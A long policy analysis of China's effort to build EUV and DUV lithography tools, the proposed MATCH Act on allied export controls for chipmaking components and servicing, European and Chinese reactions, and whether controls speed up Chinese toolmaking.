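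A 28-nanometre scanner could help China make more AI chips before it can print their finest layers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 7-nanometre wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and that 15 of them are easy enough for a Chinese scanner. A fab with 20 ASML scanners could then reserve them for the other 25 exposures and make 60 percent more wafers. For the 15 easier exposures, it would need Chinese scanners with the combined capacity of 12 ASML machines, which would mean 24 scanners if they ran at half the speed. The fab would also have to align layers printed by the two makes of scanner, whose lenses distort the image in slightly different ways. If fabs can divide the work like this, Chinese scanners might begin to matter for AI chips a few years before the mid-2030s.

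## The Shenzhen EUV prototype

A secret laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype machine that generates extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, but by December 2026 nobody had reported a working chip from it. The Chinese government wants chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The builders hired former ASML engineers and collected parts from second-hand machines. The optics have held them back most, because Zeiss makes EUV mirrors only for ASML and older scanners have no such mirrors.

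### How EUV differs from DUV

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in the best DUV scanners. Most EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.33, much lower than an immersion scanner's 1.35. With the same k1 of 0.27, a single EUV exposure could still print lines 22 nanometres apart, compared with 77 for an immersion scanner, though the practical limit for EUV is about 26.

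ASML makes this light by dropping droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber and hitting them with laser pulses 50,000 times a second. The tin becomes a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror, called the collector, focuses the light at the entrance to the scanner. This design requires a very powerful laser, a generator that releases each droplet on time, and a way to keep tin off the collector.

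Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the light travels through a vacuum and mirrors replace the lenses. The mask is also a mirror. Because of the vacuum, wafers and masks need electrostatic chucks, as wafers do in an etcher.

An ordinary mirror would absorb most of the light too. Zeiss therefore coats its mirrors with up to 100 very thin layers of silicon and molybdenum. According to *China Master EUV Much Sooner Than Expected*, an article on an investment website, a single layer reflects only about 1 percent of the light, but the full stack reflects up to 70 percent. Ten such reflections leave 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, of the light. If each mirror reflected 65 percent, 1.3 percent would remain, so a slightly worse coating can halve a machine's output.

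The shape of the mirrors is even harder to get right. A bump one nanometre high shortens the light's path by two nanometres, or 15 percent of an EUV wavelength. The change is twice the bump's height because the light travels to the mirror and back. The same bump on a DUV lens shifts the light by only 0.3 percent of its wavelength, so the mirror's error is about 50 times as harmful.

### What the laboratory has built

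Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed the project that December, relying mainly on two people with knowledge of it. Former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match the size of ASML's machines, the team made the prototype many times larger to get more power. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state research centre, worked out how to feed the EUV light into the optical system, though the optics still need a lot of refinement. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved, which employ thousands of engineers.

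Accounts differ on how far the machine has got. Reuters wrote that it had not yet produced working chips, and Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer. Exposing a coated wafer to print a test pattern is a much earlier step than making a chip, which needs dozens of aligned layers. *China reportedly builds protype EUV light source* (2025), a note from the research firm Trivium China, treated the prototype as a light source rather than a complete lithography machine.

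Chinese officials have neither confirmed nor denied the details. The state-aligned Global Times attacked the Reuters report but did not deny that the laboratory exists, as Asia Times pointed out. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines, according to the Russian news report *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Yu gave no date. Rumours from March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026 have not come true.

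### The engineers from ASML

Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Many were recently retired engineers born in China, who had the knowledge but fewer professional ties to protect. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. In the laboratory, he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases.

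The best-known recruit to China's wider EUV effort is Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021 and then moved to a state optics institute in Shanghai. His team there filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. He has since joined Beihang University in Beijing, and Asia Times found no public evidence linking him to the Shenzhen laboratory.

Governments find it harder to control this knowledge than machines or parts. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how closely the company can track them after they leave. Suing former employees may not help much either. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the engineer then declared bankruptcy and continued to work in Beijing with government support.

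Besides the veterans, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from DUV and EUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus. The footage could help the team train more people, but it cannot show how Zeiss polished a mirror or which coatings failed.

### Where the parts came from

The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Two people also told Reuters that the prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

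Most of the salvaged parts probably came from DUV scanners, because ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. SMIC once ordered one for $120 million, but American pressure on the Dutch government stopped the sale, according to The Wire China. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China anyway. Many in the industry were sceptical. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) noted that a machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in huge cargo planes and takes extensive help from ASML to install.

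ASML replied that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made, including 26 that were out of service, and that none was in China. The Hindustan Times' *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, a reprint from *The Economist*, reported that some experts still thought EUV components could have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The US government has not published any evidence, and in early July the Dutch government was not investigating the allegation.

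### Which parts need a licence

ASML's denial might not cover parts, such as motors or sensors, that it also puts in its DUV scanners. Shah, Dey and Peverieri, in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, quote the company as saying that it never shipped China any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Ball told Congress that American and allied firms may sell China some components of EUV machines. He named no part and cited no rule, but he may well have meant such shared parts.

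The control lists name the finished machine and a few special items. They cover most other parts only if those parts are specially designed for EUV. The table shows how that test applies to the main parts. The answers for groups of parts are approximate because the result depends on each part's design.

| Part | Does a sale from an allied country to China need a licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EUV scanner | Yes | On the control lists |
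| EUV mask blanks, and pellicles (films that keep dust off masks) | Generally yes | On the control lists as separate items |
| EUV mirrors, collectors and tin droplet generators | Yes | Specially designed for EUV |
| High-power lasers | Depends on power and design | Some are made for EUV, others for cutting metal |
| Stages and sensors also used in DUV scanners | Depends on the scanner | Some older DUV models are unrestricted |
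| Standard vacuum pumps, valves and power supplies | Usually not | Many other machines contain them |

The Entity List and the end-use rule can require an American company to get a licence even for a standard pump, but a German or Japanese pump maker usually does not need one. So the prototype's builders can probably buy much of their vacuum system legally.

The prototype is mixed evidence on whether component controls work. The controls did not prevent it, and if the reports about Nikon and Canon are right, some restricted parts got through. But the team made the least progress with the mirrors, which can't be salvaged from a DUV scanner. They are also much harder to divert, because the only qualified manufacturer has one customer and knows where every mirror should be.

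Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, exhibited a prototype EUV light source in the autumn of 2026 and says 90 percent of the light source's components are Chinese. Its staff said the other 10 percent were mainly key parts that the company had trouble importing, according to World Journal's *打破壟斷？中國國產EUV光源樣機現身 但落實應用還早*. Chinese firms can make these parts, but their versions are less stable. The company would not name the parts.

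### From light to a useful number of wafers

Nobody has published the power of the Shenzhen machine's light source. Elsewhere in China, Langdao claims more than 15 watts for its source, and Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reportedly reached about 100 watts. ASML's sources deliver around 500 to 600 watts.

Langdao's 15-watt EUV source probably delivers less usable light than a 15-watt ASML source would. In *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Tom's Hardware suspects that the company measured the light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it at the focus, after the collector has lost much of it. The startup's own figures support this. Its laser delivers 1,000 watts, and slightly more than 2 percent of that becomes EUV light, so the plasma emits only a little over 20 watts. The collector would have to deliver about three quarters of this light to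 leave 15 watts at the focus, which is unlikely.

A rough calculation shows how the light source's power affects output. If the photoresist needs 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a 700-square-centimetre wafer needs 21 joules. The calculation also assumes that 0.5 percent of the light at the focus reaches the wafer, after ten reflections and other losses, and that loading, measuring and moving each wafer takes another 10 seconds.

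| Power at the focus (watts) | Exposure time per wafer (seconds) | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7 | 212 |
| 250 | 17 | 134 |
| 100 | 42 | 69 |
| 15 | 280 | 12 |
| 5 | 840 | 4 |

The 100-watt machine would process only 37 wafers an hour if its mirrors reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70. It would also have to run reliably. It could make 552,000 exposures a year if it ran for 8,000 hours at 69 wafers an hour. If it ran for only half those hours and each chip needed 15 EUV layers, it could complete about 1,500 wafers a month, while a large fab makes tens of thousands.

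Langdao says its source can run for more than 100 hours without stopping, a claim that Tom's Hardware considers impressive but impossible to verify. A source that needed maintenance every 100 hours would stop 80 times in 8,000 hours. Tin that settles on the collector also gradually dims the light, so a machine can lose output while it is still running. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that progress would be meaningful once the source had enough power, was reliable and did not cause too much contamination.

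Increasing the power will take more than improving the present sources. Lin's team converted 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with the 5.5 percent it considers the commercial standard. Its laser produced pulses of up to 0.6 joules, and firing such pulses 50,000 times a second would require an average laser power of 30 kilowatts. Zhao's group adds an electrical discharge to the laser, which makes the source simpler but harder to scale up. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* notes that only one EUV scanner ever shipped with a discharge source, in 2011, before ASML settled on lasers alone.

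### How long ASML took

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines appeared in 2019. The table compares China's progress with this history. The dates for ASML's early light sources come from Tom's Hardware, and the date for its 250-watt light sources comes from The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*.

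| Milestone | ASML and other foreign firms | China |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | 2001 | Early 2025 |
| Source of roughly 10 watts | 2007 | 2026, by Langdao's less strict measure |
| Test chip with a layer printed by EUV | 2008 | Target of 2028, or 2030 according to insiders |
| Source of roughly 100 watts | 2014, in a ten-minute Japanese test | Reported by late 2025 |
| Sources of 250 watts in commercial machines | 2018–2019 | None reported |
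| Commercial chips | 2019 | No public date |

The estimate of when China will produce its first commercial chips with EUV depends heavily on the starting milestone. The first commercial chips made with ASML's EUV machines came 18 years after its prototype, and the same interval would put China's in 2043. They came 12 years after the first 10-watt source, which gives 2038, and five years after the first 100-watt test, which gives 2030. The 2030 estimate is the least reliable because it rests on an unverified figure for a type of source that ASML abandoned.

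The official target is less ambitious than it sounds, because it requires only a few working chips from a prototype, which is far short of volume production. AMD and IBM made their test chip in 2008, seven years after ASML's prototype, and volume production took ASML another 11 years. At the same pace, the Shenzhen machine would produce a test chip in 2032, so the insiders' date of 2030 requires only slightly faster progress than ASML's.

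China has good reasons to expect faster progress than ASML made. As with DUV scanners, its engineers can learn from ASML's machines and former staff, whereas ASML did not know whether EUV would work in a fab. ASML also had to wait for suitable masks and photoresists, which now exist, though China may not be able to buy them. But the advantage shrinks when a Chinese team chooses a different kind of laser or adds an electrical discharge, because the team can then learn less from ASML's experience about what will go wrong.

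China's task is harder in other ways. ASML worked for more than 20 years with Cymer and the German laser maker Trumpf, according to ANI's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, and could rely on Zeiss for mirrors. The Shenzhen team has to develop substitutes for all these suppliers at once. Huawei also keeps its teams isolated for secrecy, so they will struggle to find faults in how their parts work together.

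Most outside forecasts are later than the insiders' date. *The Economist* reported that most industry experts considered 2028 unrealistic and thought a fully functional machine could be a decade away, though they conceded that China was progressing faster than expected. According to TrendForce, UBS considers a Chinese EUV tool unlikely within ten years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the likelihood of major Chinese competition was "pretty low" (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*), but he was speaking to investors and had reason to play down the risk.

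Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also quotes a colleague at another university who sees pressure to justify state funding as a motive. Both explanations fit Langdao, which displayed its source at a trade fair without switching it on. They fit the Shenzhen machine less well because China kept it secret.

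A Chinese EUV machine could be useful well before it was good enough for ASML's customers. If a layer needs four exposures on an immersion scanner that handles 330 wafers an hour, the scanner finishes that layer on about 82 wafers an hour. The hypothetical 100-watt EUV machine would need only one exposure and would finish 69 wafers an hour, and the fab could skip the etching and deposition steps between exposures. SMIC might buy such a machine even though TSMC would not, provided that it ran most of the time and its mirrors printed a sharp image.

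## The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would close most of the gap between American and allied controls on components. Supplier countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and Germany would have a few months to adopt controls as strict as America's. After that, Washington would have to apply its own rules to their exports. In early December 2026 congressional leaders cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill. They had not yet released the final text, and the published versions differ on components, deadlines and servicing.

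### From a recommendation to the defence bill

The House Select Committee on the CCP recommended controls on components in October 2025, and lawmakers followed with a letter in February 2026. In April, Republicans and Democrats introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in both chambers. Lawmakers soon dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes at very low temperatures, but kept the ban on immersion DUV scanners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill.

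Michael Baumgartner, the Republican who had introduced the House bill, rewrote it in June as an amendment to the defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) listed for review electrostatic chucks and several other components, none of which the April bill had named.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 12 November, the chairmen of three House committees called for the final version to include the MATCH Act. A scandal that month at the chip company Nvidia added to the pressure for stricter controls, and lawmakers circulated revised texts (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

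Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bill needed on 3 December, according to a Bloomberg report by Eastland. Her sources said that the MATCH Act and two related bills had changed very little, though negotiators had softened the terms on servicing. The June list of components may therefore have survived, but it is unclear which earlier text the sources compared with the final one.

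| Provision | House bill, April 2026 | House amendment, June 2026 | Agreed version, as reported on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review of tools and components | Within 60 days | Within 90 days | Not reported |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension | 240 days, or up to 300 with an extension | Not reported |
| Components listed for review | None by name | Chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers, and certain power generators and matching networks | Not reported |
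| Servicing tools at restricted sites | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal | Licence needed | Licence needed, but no outright ban |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not reported |

Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it. The administration can lobby for late changes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a measure on AI chips removed from that year's defence bill.

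### Which components the bill would cover

Officials from the Commerce and State Departments, working with the Energy and Defense Departments, would first list the tools and components that count as chokepoints. Under the June amendment, a product qualifies if no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to American and allied versions. If the officials leave out a component named in the amendment, they must tell Congress why and certify that the government has no information suggesting the component qualifies.

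Electrostatic chucks would probably pass this test, since Kematek was still shipping only small batches at the end of 2025. So would light sources for immersion scanners, because Chinese ones are still in trials. Radio-frequency generators are harder to judge. Hengyunchang says it already mass-produces generators for 7- to 14-nanometre chips, so officials might restrict only the tailored generators for the most advanced etching. The amendment allows for this by listing only "certain" generators. Its list omits transfer valves, turbomolecular pumps and flow controllers, but it only gives examples, so officials could add them.

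Officials repeat their review every year, and a component may no longer meet the test once a Chinese company masters it. Allied suppliers could therefore have to stay out of the Chinese market while a Chinese rival is still learning to make a component, and be allowed back in when the rival is ready to compete.

A second provision would affect many more components. Both House texts restrict sales to certain sites in China, including those of every Chinese toolmaker. Allied suppliers would need licences to sell these sites any "applicable item", which covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, goods containing a chip made with American technology, and goods from factories that depend on such technology. Officials would normally refuse the licences. In the earlier example, a Japanese company could sell Naura a $20,000 generator containing $3,000 of controlled American parts.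 Under this provision, it would need a licence that it would probably not get, even if Chinese firms made equally good generators.

The definition of toolmakers' sites therefore matters more than the list of components, because Naura and AMEC would lose most of their suppliers in allied countries even if the final text dropped the list. With only the list in place, the two companies could still buy ordinary pumps and valves.

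Baumgartner's amendment may not cover Chinese component makers. The April House bill extended to companies with joint development agreements with Chinese toolmakers. That would probably have included Hengyunchang, because it developed its first chipmaking power supplies with Piotech. The amendment leaves out this wording, so Hengyunchang might still be able to buy foreign chips for its generators and sell the generators to Naura, unless officials decided that a component maker also counts as an equipment maker.

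### The deadline for allies

American diplomats would have to start negotiating as soon as the bill became law. If the president signed the June version on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 28 August 2027, or 27 October with the extension. Under the April version, they would have until 30 May, or 28 August with the extension. The April Senate bill has the same timetable, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

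At the deadline, officials would have to either certify that every supplier country had matched the American controls or give Congress a list of those that had not. The United States would then extend its own rules to exports from the listed countries. The House texts make this step mandatory. The Senate bill adds the condition that further delay would seriously harm American national security. This condition could give the administration more room not to act.

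An ally could later get the American rules lifted by adopting equivalent ones. If it then weakened its rules, for example by granting licences too freely, the United States would have 60 days to restore the American ones. The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, which protects South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers with plants there.

The June amendment also partly addresses Kevin Wolf's objection that controls imposed by the United States alone hurt American companies without stopping China. It explicitly avoids requiring controls that allies do not match in practice. That wording protects companies such as Lam Research, but it could give officials a reason to delay American controls if allies refused to cooperate.

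### American parts as leverage over ASML and Tokyo Electron

Suppose that ASML builds a $70 million immersion scanner for a fab in Shanghai, with $3 million of controlled American parts (both figures are invented). The parts make up about 4 percent of the scanner's value, far below the usual de minimis threshold of 25 percent. With a threshold of zero, the scanner would come under American rules even if ASML kept only a $500 sensor and replaced every other controlled American part.

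Replacing the sensor would not be enough either, because the scanner would still contain chips, and both House texts presume that any chip was made with American technology.

A legal claim over the scanner works only if ASML complies, and the Dutch government might tell the company not to. The bill therefore also lets Washington restrict how foreign toolmakers use American components. ASML gets its DUV light sources from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego. BIS could license Cymer's exports to the Netherlands on the condition that ASML keep the light sources out of scanners bound for China. Dutch law could not prevent BIS from enforcing this condition, because the light sources would still be in California when Cymer applied for the licence.

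If ASML ignored the condition, BIS could stop the supply of light sources altogether. That would also hold up scanners for American chipmakers, so Washington would be reluctant to do it. But ASML would have even more to lose, and would probably give up some Chinese orders rather than risk a dispute that stopped deliveries to all its customers.

ASML could try to buy light sources from Japan's Gigaphoton instead. Gigaphoton would need to make up to 90 more a year to equip as many immersion scanners as China imported annually in 2024 and 2025. ASML would have to test each scanner model with the new light source, and Gigaphoton's products may also contain American parts. Stockpiling Cymer's light sources before the deadline might be quicker if BIS did not restrict those already in Europe.

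Tokyo Electron would probably find its American parts easier to replace, since Japanese companies already make generators and flow controllers. One of its etchers might have an American generator, matching network, flow controller and pressure gauge. If each replacement took six months to test and the engineers could test two at a time, testing all four would take a year, slightly longer than the longest deadline in the June amendment. The company could finish sooner if it had already approved the replacements for other machines. It might need much longer with an entirely new supplier, since Piotech's trials of Hengyunchang's generators took more than two years.

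Denying American parts is therefore likely to work best at first and against tools with a single American supplier for an important component. It could also cost American companies sales outside China. A toolmaker that switches to Japanese generators for its Chinese customers may use them in all its machines, because building two versions is expensive and fabs want identical tools. The foreign direct product rule does not create the same incentive, because replacing the American parts would not free the tool from American jurisdiction.

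### Servicing and spare parts

American companies already refuse to service tools at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still service them. Washington has tried for years to close this gap. According to Fortune (2024), the Biden administration was urging the Dutch government in April 2024 to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that had been sold to China before Dutch export controls took effect that January.

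Both House texts define servicing broadly, to include installing, repairing and calibrating machines, updating software, training, advising on process settings and diagnosing faults remotely. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who helped SMIC interpret an error message by video call would need a licence. The restrictions also cover all sites of SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, including sites that make older chips.

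Poor maintenance would probably affect scanners sooner than etchers, especially in the production of advanced chips. VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”* explains that repeated patterning uses scanners more heavily and wears them faster, so they need regular checks and new parts to stay accurate. In the earlier example of ten critical alignments, nearly half the chips would fail once a scanner's overlay worsened to 8 nanometres, but it might still work well for older chips with wider lines. China's output of AI chips could therefore fall while its scanners appeared to be running normally.

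Calibration and software faults could appear within weeks. A fab's own engineers can make routine adjustments, but for an unfamiliar fault they may need help from ASML's specialists, who can compare it with faults in hundreds of other machines.

Parts that wear out would become a problem within months. The chamber that holds the laser's corrosive gas, for example, needs regular replacement. As an illustration, suppose a laser fires 6,000 pulses a second for a third of the time, or about 63 billion pulses a year, and its chamber lasts 50 billion pulses. It would need a new chamber every nine and a half months. If China had 270 such scanners, it would need about 340 chambers a year. With two spare chambers for each machine, the fabs could continue for about 19 months after the chambers in use wore out. A stockpile of complete scanners would therefore not be enough without spare parts.

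Lenses and wafer stages should last longer but are harder to replace. Fabs could take parts from one scanner to repair others. If they stripped a tenth of their remaining machines for parts each year, a fleet of 270 would shrink to about 197 after three years. They would also have to recalibrate each repaired machine, and swapping lenses between scanners would be especially difficult because each lens has its own small distortions.

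The best evidence on how well Chinese engineers could cope comes from their experience with American tools. SMIC has continued to make 7-nanometre chips since American toolmakers stopped servicing advanced fabs in 2022, and Hengyunchang and Naura have made replacement parts for imported tools. But these tools were for etching and deposition, where Chinese companies are strongest, and SMIC still had help with other machines from engineers from allied countries.

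China is better prepared to service scanners than it was in 2022. It has recruited former ASML engineers, a team in Shenzhen practises taking lithography machines apart, and RSLaser makes a domestic light source. These people and parts could probably keep many scanners running well enough to make older chips. Keeping hundreds of them accurate enough for AI chips would be much harder, particularly while the same specialists are trying to build new DUV and EUV machines.

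In April, analysts at Bernstein expected the bill to freeze China's advanced chipmaking capacity at its current level and make existing equipment almost impossible to maintain, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. They were describing a version under which Washington would refuse all servicing licences. Under the December compromise, companies could apply for licences with some hope of getting them. BIS might allow repairs at fabs that make older chips and refuse them at advanced ones, or it might refuse nearly all of them. The effect on Chinese fabs could therefore depend as much on BIS's licensing decisions as on the law.

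### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that China is using gaps between American and allied rules to obtain equipment for military and AI purposes. When controls apply to individual fabs, a Chinese chipmaker can buy tools for an older plant and later move them to an advanced one (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026). A country-wide ban would prevent this, and controls on whole companies would make it harder to buy tools through a new subsidiary.

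The sponsors also want to stop relying on voluntary cooperation. In April, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee, told the secretary of state that ASML planned to begin shipping some DUV machines to China as early as the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026). Dutch engineers were still working in Chinese fabs two years after the Biden administration's request on servicing. A legal deadline would put pressure on both the allies and an American administration that might prefer to trade the controls away.

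ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the bill would make American controls almost permanent, because a president alone could not withdraw them. This is true of existing controls on companies such as SMIC while the law is in force, but both House versions would expire after five years. Officials would still decide which components count as chokepoints, whether allied controls are strict enough and which licences to grant. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could use this discretion to weaken the law considerably.

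### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington's claim to authority over exports from the Netherlands. In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that every country should decide its own export controls, though he added that the Netherlands broadly shares its partners' security concerns. He also warned that such broad measures could reduce chip companies' revenue and weaken their market position.

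European law is another difficulty, because it requires the Dutch to decide export licences case by case and without singling out countries, while the bill calls for country-wide controls under which officials normally refuse licences. But other policies with the same practical effect would also satisfy the bill. The Dutch could in principle refuse Chinese applications one at a time, much as they have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the Dutch are willing to refuse nearly all of these sales.

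Dutch lobbying has been unusually open. In June, Sjoerdsma met the US commerce secretary and members of Congress in Washington, and called it "exceptional" to present Dutch concerns directly to Congress, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). On 4 December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet had also written to Congress. He declined to say whether he would use ASML's importance to American chipmakers as leverage, but said the Netherlands had to be prepared for everything, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*.

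The softer terms on servicing did not satisfy the Dutch. They still want to stop the bill and would consider how to resist it if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Being allowed to repair old scanners would preserve some of ASML's business but would not make up for lost sales of new ones.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has its own interest because Zeiss and Trumpf are important suppliers to ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said allies must agree on controls rather than have them imposed, and that there was "no leakage" under Europe's existing controls.

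This last claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence unless he meant only illegal exports. The Dutch still allow sales of a scanner model that can make 7-nanometre chips, and European suppliers can sell many components to Chinese toolmakers. Šefčovič has a stronger argument about how to close these gaps. Controls that European governments agreed to would also cover parts that American rules cannot reach, and European customs officers would have more reason to enforce them.

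ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China, which puts an upper limit on the revenue it could lose directly. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs and BIS might allow some servicing. Dutch members of parliament asked whether a servicing ban could lead to claims for breach of contract. Sjoerdsma did not directly assess this risk in either of his written replies.

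European governments could retaliate or try to protect their companies from the American rules. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, wrote that European law offers several ways to soften the effects of other countries' extraterritorial rules, but would not speculate about which the government might use. A French minister said all EU instruments remained available but that France would not react impulsively, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. An order forbidding ASML to comply could expose the company to penalties in Europe for obeying the American rules and in the United States for breaking them. Withholding scanners from American chipmakers would hurt ASML as well as its customers. European governments are therefore more likely to use these threats to gain exemptions or a longer deadline than to carry them out.

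### The risk of Chinese retaliation

Beijing has prepared legal means to punish companies that comply with the bill. According to Sjoerdsma, a Chinese decree allows countermeasures against foreign laws that apply outside their own countries, and China has announced a list of foreign organisations and people that help carry out such laws. ASML could be put on the list for refusing to repair a scanner at SMIC. China might then restrict ASML's remaining sales there or its purchases from Chinese suppliers.

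A harsh response would also hurt China. If Beijing punished ASML severely, the company would have less reason to apply for licences to service scanners in China, and China would lose a European ally in its campaign against the bill. The Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that he was working to stop the bill. After his talks there, the two countries affirmed the importance of consulting each other on export controls. For now, China probably gains more from encouraging European opposition than from threatening European companies.

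China could also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which are used to make magnets for many electric motors, including those in chipmaking tools. It suspended its export restrictions on rare earths in 2025 in return for the United States suspending its affiliates rule. The American suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027. If the president signed the MATCH Act in late December, China would be deciding how to respond just as that suspension ran out. It might restrict rare earths again immediately, or wait for the allied deadline in the hope that the United States would grant exemptions.

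Supporters of the bill could reply that giving in to such threats would let Beijing veto any new control, and that American and allied companies can stockpile magnets while Congress debates. But Chinese fabs and toolmakers can stockpile too. They have known since April that Congress might cut off their allied suppliers, and the bill would give them at least another five months to buy chucks, lasers and spare parts. The House texts allow an extension only if officials report what they have done to prevent such stockpiling. They require no report for the original deadline, although most of the buying would probably happen before it.

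## Do controls slow Chinese toolmaking or speed it up?

American export controls have made Chinese fabs more willing to buy Chinese tools, as even some defenders of the controls accept. They have also cut most large Chinese toolmakers off from American components and expertise. Critics think the new customers matter more than the lost suppliers, so China will stop needing foreign tools sooner than it otherwise would. Defenders reply that Beijing would have pursued this goal anyway, and that the controls mainly make it harder to reach. Studies of other controls have found that Chinese companies did more research after losing access to American goods. But none of them measured whether Chinese toolmakers have advanced faster since 2022 than they would have without controls.

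### The case that controls speed it up

Chinese fabs long had good reason to refuse domestic tools. A fab that tries a new etcher risks its wafers, while much of the benefit goes to the toolmaker and to other fabs that later buy an improved version. Each fab would rather let another go first, and giving the toolmaker more money does little to change that. Without customers, the toolmaker can't find its machine's faults.

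A threat to foreign supplies gives fabs a stronger reason to try Chinese tools, because a fab that expects to lose access to American etchers has to compare the Chinese machine with no new machine at all. All the fabs face the threat at once, so several may start testing domestic tools at the same time. Their orders also help pay for the toolmakers' research. Naura spent 18 percent of its revenue on research in 2024. At that rate, an extra billion yuan of orders would fund 180 million yuan of research.

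Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS argued in 2026 that the controls may be achieving something that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. They wrote that state support for toolmakers had grown since 2014, but that few fabs adopted their machines before 2022. The controls then aligned what Chinese customers wanted with what Chinese suppliers were developing, and the domestic share rose.

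The flash memory maker YMTC is probably the best example. In April 2018 the US government cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. The following year, YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, and YMTC also partnered with several Chinese toolmakers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting only out of fear that one would.

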